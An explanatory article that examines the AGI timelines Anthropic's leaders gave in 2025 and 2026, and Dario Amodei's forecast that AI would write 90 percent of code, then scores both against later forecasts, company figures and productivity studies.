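# What Anthropic's leaders predicted about AGI in 2025, and how the predictions fared

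## What did Anthropic's leaders predict in early 2025?

Anthropic is an American company that develops artificial intelligence (AI) models called Claude and sells access to them. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, founded it in 2021 with his sister Daniela and several other people who had left OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. According to Fortune (2023), he started the company because he wanted to build a model that people could trust more. Amodei had been OpenAI's vice president of research and had helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3, forerunners of ChatGPT. Jack Clark, another co-founder, had been OpenAI's policy director and by 2025 ran policy at Anthropic.

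In the first months of 2025, Amodei, Clark and the company made several public forecasts about how soon AI would become extremely capable. The largest was that AI could match Nobel Prize winners across most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. On 10 March 2025, Amodei also predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. In the second half of the year, many other forecasters switched to later dates, while Anthropic's leaders largely kept theirs. Some of the early statements give the soonest plausible date and others give the expected one, so anyone scoring the forecast has to choose which to use.

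### AGI and "powerful AI"

People in the field call a forecast of when AI will reach a given level a "timeline". That level is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work that people can do. Definitions vary. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, says in its briefing *AGI* that the term commonly means a hypothetical system at or above human level "across the vast majority of cognitive tasks".

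Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024 about the good that AI might do, called AGI "an imprecise term" with too much science fiction and hype attached to it. He preferred "powerful AI", by which he meant a model with six properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch.
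- It can use everything that a person working remotely can use (text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard, the internet), and with more skill than the most capable humans.
- It can take on a task lasting hours, days or weeks and finish it alone, asking for clarification when it needs to, as a good employee would.
- It has no body, but it can operate existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
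- The hardware that trained it can run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate on one.

Amodei summarised all this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The definition covers what the system can do, not its effects on the world. Amodei allowed a further five to ten years after its arrival for the cures and economic growth that the essay describes, because experiments, clinical trials and construction take time however clever the planner is. An unremarkable economy in 2027 would therefore not refute the forecast. Clark also distinguished capability from economic effect. In Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact* (2025), recorded on 28 March, he was "relatively bearish" about how much growth AI would bring.

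Anthropic used a shorter definition five months after the essay. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) had invited suggestions for a national AI Action Plan, and in its reply of 6 March 2025 Anthropic (2025) listed four properties: ability, interfaces, autonomy and control of physical equipment. This definition requires a model only to match Nobel Prize winners, whereas Amodei's required it to surpass them. It omits the theorems and novels, and the requirement that the model use a computer better than the best humans do. It also omits the millions of copies and their speed, although Anthropic kept the phrase "country of geniuses" to describe the result. A single slow, very expensive model could meet the four points and still fail the essay's six. Amodei repeated the 2024 definition in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, so the longer list is the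 better guide to what he personally means.

### The statements in date order

*Machines of Loving Grace* barely discusses timing. Amodei thought powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" but said it might come much later. He then set the question aside and asked the reader to assume it would arrive reasonably soon.

In an interview with the Wall Street Journal at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2025, Dario Amodei discussed when AI would be "better than almost all humans at almost everything", with robotics to follow. Slashdot's *Anthropic Chief Says AI Could Surpass 'Almost All Humans At Almost Everything'*, which reproduces a report by Ars Technica, quotes him as saying, "I don't know if it'll be 2027." He thought a later date was plausible, but not "a whole bunch longer". The reporter summarised this as a prediction of "two to three years", which is firmer than what Amodei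 said.

In February, after an international AI summit in Paris, Anthropic published a statement complaining that the governments there had shown too little urgency. The company predicted that the country of geniuses would arrive "possibly by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)". This was the first of the statements to give a firm latest date.

In its 6 March submission to OSTP, Anthropic made two different claims about timing. On the opening page, it wrote that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration". In the passage that defines powerful AI, it wrote that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". It repeated the stronger claim at the start of the conclusion, adding "we believe".

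Anthropic changed the sentence again in a website post about the submission: "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027." The company credited this to *Machines of Loving Grace*, but Amodei had not written it there. He had named 2026 as the earliest date and declined to say how likely it was.

That week, in Politico's *5 Questions for Jack Clark* (2025), Clark gave the same dates as the blog post, late 2026 or early 2027, for systems with the intellect of Nobel Prize winners or better. He introduced the forecast with "we have this notion" but said the systems "will be built". He added that they would be able to operate drones or robots.

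On 10 March, Amodei took questions at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy think tank. He said that "another two years, three years, maybe four years" of the current trend would produce models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields and able to do any remote work that humans do (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). He was "not sure of this" and put his confidence at "maybe 70 or 80 percent".

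### What each wording commits its speaker to

| Date | Statement | Latest arrival that fits it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Amodei's essay: as early as 2026, perhaps much later | No limit |
| 21 January 2025 | Amodei at Davos, in Slashdot: perhaps 2027, perhaps somewhat later | Some time after 2027, not specified |
| February 2025 | Anthropic on the Paris summit: possibly 2026 or 2027, almost certainly by 2030 | End of 2030 |
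| 6 March 2025 | Anthropic's submission, definition: as soon as late 2026 or 2027 | No limit |
| 6 March 2025 | Anthropic's submission, opening: during this Administration | 20 January 2029, when the presidential term ends |
| March 2025 | Anthropic's blog post: expected in late 2026 or early 2027 | Early 2027 |
| March 2025 | Clark to Politico: late 2026 or early 2027 | Early 2027 |
| 10 March 2025 | Amodei at the Council on Foreign Relations: two, three, maybe four years, at 70 or 80 percent | March 2029, with a 20 to 30 percent chance of missing it |

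"Could emerge as soon as" gives only an earliest date, so someone who thought powerful AI had a one-in-ten chance of arriving by 2027 could honestly write it. "We expect" is a stronger claim, because it normally means that the speaker thinks the event is more likely than not. The blog post also shortened the window from "late 2026 or 2027", which runs to the end of December 2027, to "late 2026 or early 2027", which runs only to the spring.

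Amodei's remarks on 10 March fit the submission's dates better than they fit the blog post's. Two years from that evening is March 2027. So the date that the company said it expected was, for its chief executive, the near end of a range that ran to 2029. In the submission Anthropic likewise anticipated "dramatic capability advancements" over the next two to four years, which is the same range. The claim about the Administration is harder to square with him. It admits no doubt at all, yet Amodei left a 20 to 30 percent chance that powerful AI would not exist by March 2029, seven weeks after the term ends. (He did not spell out what the percentage covered. It came directly after the two-to-four-year forecast, and the failure he described was progress stopping at once or within months, so it seems fair to attach it to the whole forecast, window included.)

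By March 2025, the forecast was a company position. In October 2024, Dario Amodei had presented it as his own view, writing "I think" on his personal website. By March, Anthropic had made it in the first person plural in a letter to a White House office, and the head of policy was repeating it to the press with the word "we". The change was deliberate. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison quoted an announcement by Clark that in 2025 he and Anthropic would be "more forthright" about their views, especially on the speed of AI progress.

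Willison said he tends to ignore such statements from AI labs, which are "raising money and trying to influence US technical policy". Anthropic was doing both, and at the time of the Davos interview it was negotiating a $2 billion investment that would value it at $60 billion. Willison made a partial exception for Clark because of the quality of Clark's newsletter. The suspicion is reasonable, but a company with those motives has more reason to make vague promises of imminent breakthroughs than to name a date less than two years away, which was bound to embarrass it if the prediction failed. The possibility that Amodei had persuaded himself is harder to rule out than salesmanship. He conceded at the Council on Foreign Relations that he might be "high on my own supply".

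### Why they thought it would come so soon

Amodei based his argument on what are now known as scaling laws, a pattern he and some colleagues noticed at OpenAI in 2019 and 2020. Models trained with more computing power and more data improved at all kinds of cognitive tasks. They had measured this on models that cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train, and they forecast that it would still hold at $10 billion. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that models in 2019 could barely produce a coherent paragraph. The trend implied that five years later they would converse like people, help programmers and earn billions of dollars. By 2025 they did, and he thought the same trend would lead to the country of geniuses in a few more years.

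These predictions depend on the trend continuing. Cam Kerry of the Brookings Institution, another think tank, asked Amodei what would happen if developers ran out of training data around 2030. Amodei replied that reasoning models, a new type of system, need less data because they work through problems at length and then learn from that work. This had so far helped mostly with mathematics and programming, but he did not think it would be very difficult to extend to many other areas. He added that two or three more years of progress might be enough to reach genius level before the data ran out. Reasoning models also made Clark confident. He told Politico that in 2024 a model that made a mistake would keep making it in more complicated and expensive ways, whereas models now detected their mistakes, went back and started again without being told to.

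When asked what was most likely to stop progress, Amodei named three things: an interruption to the supply of AI chips, for instance because of a war over the territory where they are made; a stock-market shock large enough to cut off AI companies' funding; and the possibility that training models on their own output works less broadly than it had seemed to. The third bears most directly on the forecast, because Nobel-level ability in "most fields" requires the gains in mathematics and code to carry over to fields where answers are harder to check.

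### What Anthropic asked the government to do by 2027

The energy request in Anthropic's OSTP submission made much more sense if powerful AI was coming soon. Anthropic projected that by 2027, training a single leading model would take computing clusters drawing about five gigawatts, and it proposed a national target of 50 additional gigawatts for the AI industry by the same year. There would be little reason to build that fast if powerful AI were due in 2035. On 10 March, Amodei explicitly linked the target to his forecast, saying the industry would need perhaps 50 additional gigawatts by 2027 to fully power AI with all the properties he had been describing. He put that at about what the whole American grid had added in 2024. Much of the rest of the submission would make sense on almost any timeline, including tighter export controls on chips, better security at AI companies and more use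 of AI by federal agencies.

The date also made two smaller requests more urgent. Anthropic wanted the government to build up its ability to test models for biological-weapon and cybersecurity risks before the advances it expected over the following two to four years. It also wanted the Census Bureau to add questions about AI to its surveys, because it thought large economic effects would probably start to show in 2025.

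### The coding prediction

Amodei made his most quoted forecast of the period on 10 March, in answer to a question about jobs at the Council on Foreign Relations. "We are not far from the world," he said, "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code". He expected this "in three to six months". He said more tentatively that "in twelve months, we may be in a world" with AI "writing essentially all of the code".

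Counting from that evening, the 90 percent forecast was due between 10 June and 10 September 2025, and the "essentially all" forecast was due on 10 March 2026. Amodei said only that "essentially all" "may" happen, so strictly he would not be wrong if it didn't. The 90 percent forecast was firmer, qualified only by "I think".

He added that a person would still have to specify what the software was for, settle the overall design, fit the new code to code that others had written and judge whether the design was secure. As long as tasks like these remained, he thought, AI would make human programmers more productive. He expected that eventually "all those little islands will get picked off by AI systems", but he gave no date. The forecast for June to September 2025 was therefore about who would write the code, and it could come true even if everyone who decides what code to write kept their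 job.

The coding forecast is also vague in ways that affect how to score it. Amodei gave no percentage of confidence for either date; his 70 or 80 percent applied to the forecast about Nobel-level AI. He didn't say whether "the code" meant Anthropic's own, the software industry's or everyone's, or whether it included short scripts that people run once and throw away.

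## What did they say as other forecasts moved later?

In the second half of 2025, many people who follow AI closely decided that AGI was further away than they had thought in the spring. On Metaculus, which pools its users' forecasts, the expected date for AGI moved from July 2031 at the start of the year to November 2033 about twelve months later. Rob Wiblin, who presents a podcast for the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, thought this shift fairly reflected the mood in the industry (*What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, 2026). Anthropic had expected powerful AI by early 2027, which was about four years earlier than the Metaculus date at the start of the year and more than six years earlier at the end.

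### Why other forecasters moved

The optimism of early 2025 came largely from OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3. In January, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was confident it knew how to build AGI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who is usually more careful, thought AGI was probably three to five years away. In the spring, a small group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and then improves itself very quickly. The forecasters themselves expected an AI that could outperform any human programmer to arrive about a year and a half later than it does in the scenario.

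Companies train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, and the training strengthens whatever it was doing when it got the right answer. This works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and code. People hoped the skill would carry over to messier work, because models trained earlier to follow instructions had become helpful with almost everything users asked. As 2025 went on, the new models got much better at mathematics and code but still could not reliably book a flight or organise an event. A senior employee of one AI company told Wiblin that this had lengthened his own timeline, because it closed off a possible route to very fast progress. In March, Amodei had named weak carry-over as one of the things that could stop the trend.

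Another worry was how much computing further progress would need. Reasoning models do better partly because they spend longer on each question, and Wiblin, relying mainly on analyses by the philosopher Toby Ord, attributed more than two-thirds of their improvement to the extra time. Developers could go from no thinking time to a minute, but the world does not have enough chips to give every ordinary question ten minutes or a hundred. More reinforcement learning also looked likely to need a lot of computing. A model may write hundreds of pages of reasoning and learn only whether the final answer was right, not which steps mattered. Ord estimated that this might be one-millionth as efficient, per unit of computing, as the older method of training models to predict the next word. He had little data, since the companies keep most of the figures secret. If he was roughly right, developers had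 already made two large gains that they could not repeat soon.

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster whose interviews with AI researchers are popular in the industry, emphasised a different weakness, which was that models stop improving at a job almost at once, while a new employee gets better for months. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) pointed out that AI companies were paying for practice environments to teach models web browsing and Excel skill by skill. He argued that this would be pointless if models would soon learn on the job as people do. He called himself moderately bearish in the short term and "explosively bullish" in the long term. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, was harsher. In October he called AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) "slop" and thought they would need another decade to work.

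*AI 2027* moved its forecast later for a more technical reason. Its first model left out that improvements to AI get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so some of AI's help will only keep research going at its old pace. Adding this pushed the forecast back by one to two years.

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and the public took it for a flop. Wiblin says in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) that the model was exactly on the existing trend. People had expected it to be above the trend, and many took their disappointment as evidence of a slowdown.

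### Clark, Kaplan and the rest of 2025

On 25 June 2025, Jack Clark appeared before the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. When Darin LaHood, a Republican member, asked about a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, Clark replied that Anthropic expected extremely powerful systems "in the coming 18 months or so" and added, "End of 2026 is when we expect truly transformative technology to arrive" (US Congress, 2025). That was slightly earlier than anything the company had said in March.

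In his prepared statement for the same hearing, *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025), Clark said only that powerful AI "could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027". Shortly after the exchange with LaHood, he told another member that very powerful systems would arrive in "single-digit years", which could mean as late as 2034. He therefore gave the committee three different forecasts in one morning. Anthropic's statements in March had been inconsistent in the same way. In both spoken answers he was arguing for legislating quickly, which did not require a precise date.

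That autumn, Clark wrote that things were "pretty well on track". In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (November 2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, took this as confirmation that Anthropic still held something like its March forecast. He saw no public evidence that Amodei or the company had moved to later dates. He knew of nobody else at Anthropic with a timeline as short as Clark's and Amodei's, although he thought many of their colleagues expected powerful AI only somewhat later.

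Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist and another of its founders, gave a wider range in December. In The Guardian's *Ultimate Risk: AI Pioneer Warns of Danger of Humans Losing Control*, he said that people would have to decide whether to let AI systems train themselves to become more powerful, and that the decision could come between 2027 and 2030. That decision is different from the arrival of powerful AI, but the two are closely related, and the end of Kaplan's range is three years after the company's date.

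### Amodei in early 2026

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that powerful AI "could be as little as 1–2 years away" but might be "considerably further out". Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes* shortened this to say that such AI could be two years away and dropped the caveat, much as the reporting from Davos had a year earlier.

Amodei gave probabilities the next month in an interview with Patel, *We are near the end of the exponential*. He was 90 percent sure of getting a country of geniuses within ten years. He attributed about half of the remaining 10 percent to disasters, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroyed the chip factories. The other half was the chance that AI would never fully master tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental scientific discovery or writing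 a novel. He also had "a hunch", "more like a 50/50 thing", that it would take one to two years, or maybe one to three.

Patel put the sceptics' objections of 2025 to him, and his answers explain why he had not changed his forecast. On whether training on some tasks improves performance on others, he compared reinforcement learning with early language models. As he remembered it, GPT-1 was trained on a narrow collection of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text, and general ability appeared only when OpenAI trained GPT-2 on a broad sample of the internet. He thought reinforcement learning was at the same stage, having begun with mathematics competitions and spread to code and then to many other tasks. He said Anthropic was already seeing substantial improvement carry over to work that nobody can check automatically.

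Amodei was less sure that learning on the job mattered at all. A model can hold about a million tokens (pieces of words) in view, which he estimated would take a person days or weeks to read, and it learns from them while it works. He thought this and ordinary training might be enough, and that there was a good chance of solving the rest within a year or two. Patel replied that programming is unusual because the codebase already contains most of what a new employee would have to learn. Amodei did not really answer this objection. Much of what a video editor learns about an employer's taste over six months, for example, was never written down.

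Patel also asked why Amodei, given these beliefs, was not buying far more computing power. Two months earlier, Amodei had told an interviewer that Anthropic was more responsible about such purchases than its competitors. He answered Patel that he was surer about the technology than about the revenue, which might lag by one or two years and conceivably by five. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year. If that continued, it would reach $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027, but a company that bought enough hardware for that and was wrong by a year would go bankrupt. As an example of such an error, he described a country of geniuses arriving in mid-2028 instead of mid-2027. The risk of bankruptcy is a good reason for caution, but his answer also means that he took a one-year delay seriously enough to plan the company's largest purchases around it.

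### Did the dates hold?

Clark published his most careful forecast in May 2026, in *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026). He estimated a chance of about 60 percent that by the end of 2028 a leading AI model would be able to train its own successor with no human involvement. He did not expect this in 2026 and gave it a 30 percent chance for 2027. He gave the same forecast to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, saying that by the end of 2028 someone would more likely than not be able to tell an AI system to make a better version of itself and leave it to do so.

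Clark based the estimate on public tests of the separate skills that AI research needs. One measures whether a model can reproduce the results of a scientific paper from its code, and the best score on the hardest tasks rose from about 21.5 percent in September 2024 to 95.5 percent in December 2025. Another tests whether models can improve smaller models through further training. They scored 25 to 28 percent on it in April 2026, compared with 51 percent for human researchers. Clark concluded that AI could automate much, perhaps all, of the engineering. He was more cautious about 2027 because he thought research also needs some creativity and unorthodox ideas, which AI had not yet shown in a major way. He said that if what he forecast had not happened by the end of 2028, he would conclude that current methods had a fundamental deficiency. The March 2025 statements did not include a date by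 which their authors would change their minds.

In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws continued for "only a year or two longer".

| Date said | Wording | Implied arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 25 June 2025 | Clark, speaking to the US Congress: "end of 2026" | End of 2026 |
| 25 June 2025 | Clark, in writing: "could be buildable" | Late 2026 or early 2027 at the soonest |
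| Autumn 2025 | Clark, as cited by Redwood Research: "pretty well on track" | Late 2026 or early 2027, unchanged |
| December 2025 | Kaplan to The Guardian, on letting AI train itself | Decision between 2027 and 2030 |
| January 2026 | Amodei: as little as one to two years, perhaps much longer | 2027 or January 2028 at the soonest |
| February 2026 | Amodei to Patel: one to two years, maybe three, at 50/50 | February 2027 to February 2029 |
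| May 2026 | Clark, on AI training its successor: 30 percent for 2027, about 60 percent by the end of 2028 | More likely than not by the end of 2028 |
| June 2026 | Amodei: "a year or two longer", likely | June 2027 to June 2028 |

Amodei's range has hardly moved. In March 2025 it was March 2027 to March 2029. In February 2026 he said one to three years, which covers almost exactly the same period. His confidence seems to have dropped from 70 or 80 percent to about 50, but the drop may be smaller than it looks, because elsewhere in the February interview he claimed "very high conviction" that it would happen within a few years and treated 2028 as the slow end of what was plausible.

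By June 2026, the earliest date in Amodei's range was the middle of 2027, a few months after the end of the window in Anthropic's blog post. He did not present this as a delay. He told Patel that *Machines of Loving Grace* had predicted powerful AI in "2026, maybe 2027", remembering the essay's forecast as firmer than it was. He added that he wouldn't be surprised to be wrong by a year or two, which would extend the forecast to as late as 2029.

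Clark's forecasts moved further. In June 2025 he told Congress to expect transformative technology by the end of 2026. In May 2026 he thought it more likely than not that AI would be able to run AI research alone by the end of 2028. These are different forecasts, and an AI could in principle match Nobel Prize winners before it could run AI research alone, but a long gap between the two seems unlikely. Millions of fast copies of a genius should be able to do AI research, as Greenblatt argues, and the creativity that Clark found missing is a large part of what Nobel committees reward.

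### How opinion swung back

Most of the pessimism had gone by the time Wiblin published his explanation of it. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and in December tens of thousands of programmers found they could leave it to finish substantial projects. Some posted entire games and apps it had built from one short request over 10 or 20 hours. Karpathy reversed himself within two months of the "slop" remark, writing that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer".

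Wiblin saw no progress on learning on the job, or on anything else sceptics had thought was missing. His explanation is that more data and computing power had made mistakes rarer at each step of a long task. Small gains of this kind can suddenly make a model useful to people who had given up on it. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and doesn't correct its errors, will complete a 100-step task about 37 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, it will complete the task about 90 percent of the time.

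Measured progress had not slowed during the pessimistic months. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines about 40 tests of AI into one score, had been rising two to three times faster since September 2024 than in the two years before. Other ways of analysing the data show a smaller acceleration, but Wiblin found none in which late 2025 was slower than earlier years. Amodei had made this argument in January, in a passage that the engineer Glenn Lockwood quotes on his website. He said that public opinion swings between believing AI has hit a wall and believing it has made a breakthrough, while the models' abilities rise smoothly. He was right, and anyone who had moved to later dates because progress seemed to be stalling was wrong about the measured trend. By July, Wiblin had also decided that extra thinking time accounted for less of the improvement than he had believed, which weakens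 one of the main technical arguments for later dates.

The sceptics' point about carry-over has held up better. Opus 4.5 was good at working alone because Anthropic had trained it to, as Wiblin noted at the time. Code is also the easiest kind of work to check, and AI companies had concentrated on it most. Both sides should have expected success there, so it does little to settle whether the same methods will produce a Nobel-level biologist by 2027. The shift in opinion back towards Anthropic is also weak evidence, because anyone who keeps the same forecast for long enough will sometimes match the prevailing view. None of the predicted AGI dates, which ranged from late 2026 to 2033, had arrived when opinion shifted.

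Some sceptics' forecasts had been much further from Anthropic's than Metaculus's was. The researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu appeared on Patel's podcast in an episode called *AGI is still 30 years away*. The change in mood did not settle the argument with them either. In July 2026, Wiblin still listed the gap between tidy and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI.

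## Did AI come to write 90 percent of code?

AI was not writing 90 percent of the world's code by September 2025, or 90 percent of Anthropic's by the usual way of counting. It had reached that share on some of the company's teams, and by late 2026 it had probably reached it, or come close, across the whole company. Amodei never said whose code he meant or what counted as code, so some people have called his forecast right and others have called it wrong.

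The usual measure is merged code, which engineers have accepted into a shared codebase. Engineers also produce a lot of code that is never merged, such as a short script to draw one graph. AI writes a larger share of these scripts than of merged code, so counting them raises its overall share.

### Anthropic's own code

Claude was writing very little of Anthropic's code when Amodei made the forecast. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 article that Clark co-wrote, Claude's share of merged code was in the low single digits until February 2025. That month the company released a preview of Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude edit and run code itself instead of suggesting lines for an engineer to paste in. For the forecast to hold even at Anthropic, Claude's share had to rise from almost nothing to 90 percent in about half a year.

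In September 2025, as the six months ran out, he said that "70, 80, 90% of the code written at Anthropic is written by Claude". Only the top of that range meets the forecast. Ryan Greenblatt quotes the remark in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, published that autumn.

Amodei went further in October, in a conversation with Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce. He said that some people thought the forecast was wrong, but that within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with, it was "absolutely true". When Benioff asked whether the model was really writing 90 percent of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei said it was on "many teams" but "not uniformly". This qualification got less attention than the claim. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, for example, ran the headline *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*.

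Greenblatt concluded from these remarks, and from private conversations with Anthropic staff, that AI was writing about 50 percent of the company's merged code. A minority of teams had reached 90 percent. He thought the company-wide figure was probably closer to 90 percent than to 50 if it included all code that was at all useful, even scripts run once, though this was hard to measure. His 50 percent was an outsider's estimate, but Anthropic had published no figure of its own.

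In January 2026, Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, said that he had not written any code by hand for more than two months and that "pretty much 100%" of Anthropic's code came from AI. A company spokesperson gave Beatrice Nolan of Fortune a lower company-wide figure of between 70 and 90 percent, and a figure of about 90 percent for Claude Code itself (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*).

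In June, Anthropic published a measured figure. Claude had written more than 80 percent of the lines of code that the company merged in May 2026. According to a footnote, Anthropic's leaders had been saying 90 percent or more because their estimates included scripts and experimental code. The footnote also gives two reasons the 80 percent figure may be too low. Anthropic's system for tracing code back to Claude misses some of it, and other software, not people, generated some of the remaining lines. The true share of merged code could therefore have been 90 percent by May, but the published figure doesn't establish that.

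More recent numbers are higher but less well defined. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, said on a podcast that Claude writes "90%-plus" of the company's code, TechSpot reported. On 27 October 2026, the French technology site LeMagIT covered Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing under the headline *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* ("90 percent of Claude's code is now written by Claude"). If that figure refers to merged lines, Anthropic has reached the target by the strict measure, about a year late. It may equally refer to the broader count its leaders have used before.

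### Everyone else's code

In March 2025 Amodei spoke of "the world" and "the code", and most listeners would have taken him to mean software in general. On that reading he was wrong by a wide margin. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in April 2025 that AI was generating about 30 percent of the company's code, and Salesforce gave a similar figure. A study published in Science in January 2026 examined functions (small self-contained pieces of a program) written in Python on GitHub, the site where most of the world's software is built. Nolan reports that AI had written about 29 percent of the functions from the United States and a smaller share of those from elsewhere. The study covers a period before its publication, so the 29 percent figure was probably out of date when it appeared, but nothing suggests that the real figure was near 90 percent.

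Some small companies were much further along. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, said that AI had written at least 95 percent of the code at about a quarter of the companies the firm backed in winter 2025. A new company has no old codebase to understand and few people to review new code.

The current industry-wide share is surprisingly hard to determine. Amplifying (2026), a research group that tracks coding agents, sampled the 600 most recent public pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) on GitHub in August. Of these, 21 percent carried a visible sign that an agent had been involved. In a larger sample of 1,990, labelled 1 December, Amplifying found 17.8 percent. The difference is small enough to be chance, so it isn't good evidence of a decline. Both figures miss any AI work that leaves no public trace, and neither measures how many lines each change contained.

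The volume of code on GitHub suggests a much larger share. Developers made about one billion commits (saved sets of changes) there in 2025, according to Anthropic, and by mid-2026 they were making 275 million a week, about 14 times the earlier rate. If people were still making as many by hand as in 2025 and AI accounted for all the growth, AI would be making about 93 percent of commits. This is an upper-end guess, because some agents save their work after every instruction, producing many very small commits, and ordinary automated tools make commits too. In late 2026, AI could plausibly be writing anywhere from a third to most of all new code.

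### Scoring the two deadlines

| Code counted | 90 percent by 10 September 2025 | "Essentially all" by 10 March 2026 | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All software | Missed by a wide margin | Missed by a wide margin | No reliable figure for lines |
| Anthropic, merged code | Missed: about 50 percent that autumn | Missed, on the published figures | Over 80 percent in May 2026, perhaps 90 by October |
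| Anthropic, including one-off scripts | Unclear, possibly close | Unclear, possibly close | 90 percent or more, by leaders' estimates |
| Some Anthropic teams | Probably met | Met by some engineers, such as Cherny | Met |

The second row is the fairest test, because merged lines are what most people mean by the code an engineer has written, and judging the forecast on Anthropic's code alone is already generous to Amodei. The third row can't be scored properly because nobody has published a count of throwaway scripts. A miss on "essentially all" matters less because that forecast was more tentative.

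Greenblatt tried to work out how bad the September miss was. He took "three to six months" to imply about a 65 percent chance of success within six months, and a careful forecaster who gives those odds will be wrong about a third of the time. He expected the forecast to come true 9 to 15 months after Amodei made it, between December 2025 and June 2026. Anthropic's figure of more than 80 percent comes from the fourteenth month, so even Greenblatt may have been slightly too optimistic. Still, going from low single digits to over 80 percent in 15 months is very fast, and anyone who dismissed the forecast as absurd in March 2025 was more wrong about Anthropic than Amodei was.

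### What a 90 percent share is worth

Patel pointed out to Amodei in February 2026 that compilers, the programs that turn a programmer's code into instructions a machine can run, have in a sense written all software for decades. He used the example to show that even a very high share of machine-written lines does not measure how much more people get done.

The share can also rise without AI replacing any human work. Suppose an engineer writes 100 lines of code a day, and AI adds 900 lines for charts and test pages that nobody badly needs. AI now writes 90 percent of the code, but the engineer's useful output has hardly changed. Greenblatt expected some of this at Anthropic, where staff also had reasons to use Claude as much as possible, such as testing their own product. He guessed that engineers on a team where AI wrote 90 percent of the code would be less than twice as productive.

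In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024. If engineers had kept typing as much as before and Claude had written the rest, Claude's share would have been 87.5 percent. A figure of "more than 80 percent" is therefore compatible with people writing as much code as they did in 2024.

Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Some of the extra code was valuable, though. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. Probably nobody would have done it without Claude.

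The company's later research suggests that at least some of the extra code was useful. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the research, adds that commits per engineer had grown to 5.1 times their December 2025 level, and that engineers deleted or reversed agents' code no more often than people's. The researchers cautioned that employees had not adopted agents at random. If the keenest or most capable engineers started first, some of the improvement may be due to them rather than the agents.

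When agents write code faster, more of the delay also comes from waiting for people. Wilmers and colleagues found that by August 2026, agents directed by employees worked six hours for every hour an employee worked, and that human attention had become the limit on what they could produce. According to the Korean summary, about 80 percent of the time in these sessions was spent waiting for a person to respond. An engineer in that position gains very little from an agent that writes code twice as fast.

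#### How much faster do engineers think they are?

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview, then its strongest model, compared with what they would produce without AI. It asked them to consider only projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. The company thought the real figure was somewhat lower, since many people may not have considered the question carefully and developers are known to overestimate how much AI helps them.

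The best evidence of that overestimation is a randomised trial METR ran in the first half of 2025. It involved 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 real tasks from projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time on the tasks by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 percent. They actually took 19 percent longer when they were allowed to use AI.

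The trial is a good reason to distrust polls like Anthropic's, but it doesn't show that AI was slowing down the company's engineers a year later. It covered a small group who knew their code so well that they had little to gain from AI, and the models were much weaker than those of 2026.

METR started a second trial in August 2025, but said in February 2026 that the results were unreliable. Developers who had taken part before finished about 18 percent faster with AI, and new recruits about 4 percent faster, but neither result was clearly distinguishable from no effect. The results were unreliable mainly because many developers now refused to take part, or withheld some of their tasks, to avoid working without AI. The trial therefore probably missed the people and the work that AI helped most. METR thought developers were probably gaining more from AI than in early 2025, but it could not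 say how much more.

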